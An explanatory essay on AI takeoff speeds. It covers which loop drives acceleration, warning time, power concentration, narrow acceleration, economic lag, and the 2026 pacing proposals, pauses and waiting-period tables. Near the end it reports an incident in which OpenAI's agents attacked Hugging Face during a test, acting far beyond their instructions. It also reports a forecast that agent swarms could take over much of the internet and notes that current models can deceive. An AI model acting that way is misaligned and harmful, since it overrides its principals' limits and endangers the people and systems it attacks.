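| Whether later steps take months or days | Speed-up from AI researchers: 8x or 417x | A year's worth of software progress takes six and a half weeks or less than a day |
| How likely a threefold acceleration is by 2029 | Chance of full automation by the end of 2028: 15% or 30% | The combined chance is about 9% or 17% |

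## What difference does it make which loop drives the takeoff?

Two equally fast takeoffs could leave the rest of the world in very different positions, depending on which loop drives them. A few companies could carry out the whole takeoff themselves if better software on existing chips is enough, but a takeoff that depends on new chips and factories needs suppliers, workers and governments in many countries.

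### How much warning would outsiders get?

Chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide. A software takeoff needs no construction, and companies use their best systems internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing.

Two scenarios that Forethought finds fairly plausible would give very different amounts of warning. In the gradual one, software and chip research can't sustain an acceleration without new factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as robots expand the industry. In the rapid one, software alone raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip-making before software progress visibly slows. Outsiders would have more time to respond in the gradual scenario, but they might not use it,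 since the early years would look like ordinary growth.

Disclosure could make up for some of the missing warning. The commentator Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to know how much of the loop companies have automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could also require independent tests before a company uses a new system internally, or place outside auditors inside companies, just as the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants.

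### How far could a leader pull ahead?

Forethought argues that a software explosion would concentrate power. Whoever had the most chips and the best algorithms would advance fastest, and most AI computing power is in the United States. One country or even one company might end up far ahead, and its leaders might then use AI to stage a coup.

An explosion that needed better chips would give some influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needed the full chain would also involve mining, construction and energy, and countries such as China and Saudi Arabia that can expand industry quickly. But spreading power among more countries need not favour democracies. Forethought thinks authoritarian states might do better in the full-chain case, because they regulate building less and can force higher saving.

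The main evidence on the other side is that leads in AI have been short. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and usually lead Chinese models by no more than 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

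This is reassuring only at today's pace. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a four-month lead means having about twice as much of it as rivals. If progress became ten times as fast and the lead stayed at four months, the leader would have about 2,000 times as much. Comparisons of released models can also understate the lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Rivals can't train on a model's answers until they can use it.

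How long a lead lasts depends on whether the loop sustains itself. In the earlier case, where full automation makes software progress 20 times as fast and r is 0.7, the first company gains about a year and a half's worth of progress in three months. If a rival starts the same burst three months later, the gap shrinks to about four months' worth by the end of the leader's first year, because the leader has slowed down. With r above 1, the gap would keep growing until the leader approached the limits of software.

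Even a temporary gap could be dangerous. Chan and colleagues think that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyber warfare, and that its rivals might attack first if they expected this.

### Who could slow it?

The next table combines Forethought's account of who would control each type of explosion with the outside parties that could plausibly hold it up.

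| What the explosion needs | Who controls it | Who else could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | The governments over them, mainly the American one, and data centre operators |
| Software and better chips | The same owners, with indirect influence from the chip industry | Chip designers, manufacturers and toolmakers, and their governments |
| Software, better chips and many more factories | All of these, plus much of the industrial base | Authorities that grant land and permits, energy suppliers, local residents |

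A takeoff through factories could face many obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers have cancelled $85 billion of American data centre projects in three years. In a software takeoff, cancelled building projects or export controls on new chips would have little immediate effect, because the chips would already be running.

There are fewer ways to slow a software takeoff than a hardware one, but each is more powerful. One government could in principle regulate most of the leading AI companies, whereas no single government controls the whole chip supply chain. Chan and colleagues propose working with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads, which would work even if companies needed no more chips.

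### Could AI research accelerate without the rest?

The software loop needs only narrow capabilities, the ones that improve algorithms, so it could speed up without the broad ones that change the economy. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, broad capabilities accelerate only if

self-loop + narrow loop + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when software improves by 1%. The last term is the percentage change in pass-through for each 1% improvement in software. It is negative if software gains become less useful outside AI research.

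Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.33, as they do when λ = 1 and β = 2/3. Each doubling of software then raises software's growth rate by 26%. If each doubling also cuts pass-through by 30%, the last term is about −0.5 and the total falls to 0.82. After ten doublings, software is improving ten times as fast as it was at the start, but broad capabilities are growing less than a third as fast as they did at the start.

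Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials through computational chemistry while messier work barely changes. The boundary between narrow and broad acceleration is not sharp, since programming and mathematics are also worth a lot to the economy.

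If a narrow system found a way to learn from far less data, pass-through would rise, possibly after a long period of little effect on the wider economy. So a slow start in medicine or manufacturing would not prove that the acceleration would stay narrow.

Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow acceleration could give society more time to respond. This would help less if hacking were one of the early superhuman skills, because a narrow ability can do a lot of damage without raising economic output.

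### Why the economy would lag behind

Even broad capabilities would not raise output immediately. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test, approve and bring into use. If an AI system designed it in a day, the other steps would still take eight years, so the whole process would be only about 1.25 times as fast. Chan and colleagues argue that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress, because scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation take time.

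Because adoption adds a further delay, Davidson expected takeoff to last about three years measured by AI capability but about ten years measured by actual use.

Better AI could shorten some of these steps, for instance by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail in trials. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) forecasts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. That would require much faster testing and approval, as well as faster discovery.

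The gap between AI capability and economic output would probably be widest in a software takeoff, because software could improve a thousandfold while the stock of machines outside the data centres stayed almost the same. A takeoff driven by building factories, robots and power stations raises output as it proceeds, because these are part of the economy.

The delay would not slow harms and benefits equally. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture, distribute and administer every dose of a vaccine. In cyber security, by contrast, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, according to Chan and colleagues.

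Institutions would also have less time to adjust. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that job losses may do more harm when they happen quickly, as some economists think happened when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing workers.

### The pauses and proposals of 2026

Most takeoff models leave out the possibility that people will deliberately slow AI down. This became a practical question in 2026. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely based on nuclear arms control, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mechanism would need all the leading companies to take part, and a way to check that they had.

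Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that frontier development seemed to have slowed by August, though without any formal agreement. The White House was planning to vet leading models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* made the word "pacing" common. Daniel Eth, in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 mph. According to Noahpinion, the biggest question in the debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI, which is the software loop.

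In September, Amodei proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was helping with research. There was little public evidence for this, since the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no visible change in trend up to September.

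President Trump was sceptical, and AP reported at the end of September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. But his administration sponsored a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most powerful models that month to work on safety. It later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

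On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks very substantial. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress. More than 100 additional staff were moving to safety and related work, according to UA.News's Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

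*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns the proposal into an outline for American legislation. The outline includes risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with two measures that would directly affect takeoff speed. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to develop the next. The other would either limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities or, as Amodei prefers, forbid them to train and deploy models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards.

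OpenAI responded the same day by proposing a movable cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving up a level. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate this differently.

### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

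Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for capabilities research. The next table adds such waits to the earlier example, in which r is 1.5 and a new model arrives every three months.

| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Software improvement after one year | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
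| None | 5.7x | 28 months |
| 14 days | 5.4x | 29 months |
| 60 days | 4.4x | 35 months |
| 90 days | 3.9x | 39 months |

The 14-day rule makes little difference here, but a 90-day rule adds almost a year. Progress still accelerates in every row, because a wait lengthens each cycle of the loop without changing r. If better software cut training time to three weeks, a 90-day wait would become the slowest step and limit the loop much more. Amodei's proposal also allows a regulator to extend the wait.

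### The case for pacing and the case against

The best argument for pacing is that some safety work takes time and has only recently become possible. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying that year's models to learn about the risks of agents would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

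Amodei also cites a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He worries that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. That is his guess, but the incident shows that agents can act far outside their instructions.

Pacing would also delay AI's benefits, though perhaps by less than it seems. If clinical trials and construction determine when the benefits arrive, setting AI research back by a few months will delay them by less than that. The delay would be longer if AI could also speed up trials and construction.

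Competition with China is a more serious objection. In the table's example, a 90-day rule delays a thousandfold improvement by 11 months, which is most or all of a 6–12 month lead. A rule that applied only to American companies could therefore let Chinese companies take the lead, if they had enough chips to keep going at full speed. Amodei wants to keep export controls for this reason, and rejects a complete halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States can take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

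A pause is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original November date for Anthropic's training run, and that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as capabilities research. Embedded evaluators could check some of this, but they would still need a definition of the speed limit. According to Mowshowitz, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks keeping control of AI would require a cap on the rate of progress, but doesn't know a good way to set one.

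Critics also accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competitors. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this because companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, while AI regulation is now a prominent public issue. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also opposes a slowdown, but he has a financial interest because Nvidia sells AI chips.

Companies may not be able to solve these problems by agreement, since competition law could treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. A law would remove that obstacle, but Chan and colleagues warn that the government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favourite. They still want governments to prepare tools for pacing, including limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period and ways to verify international agreements. If a software takeoff lasted only months, a legislature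 that waited for clear evidence would probably act too late.
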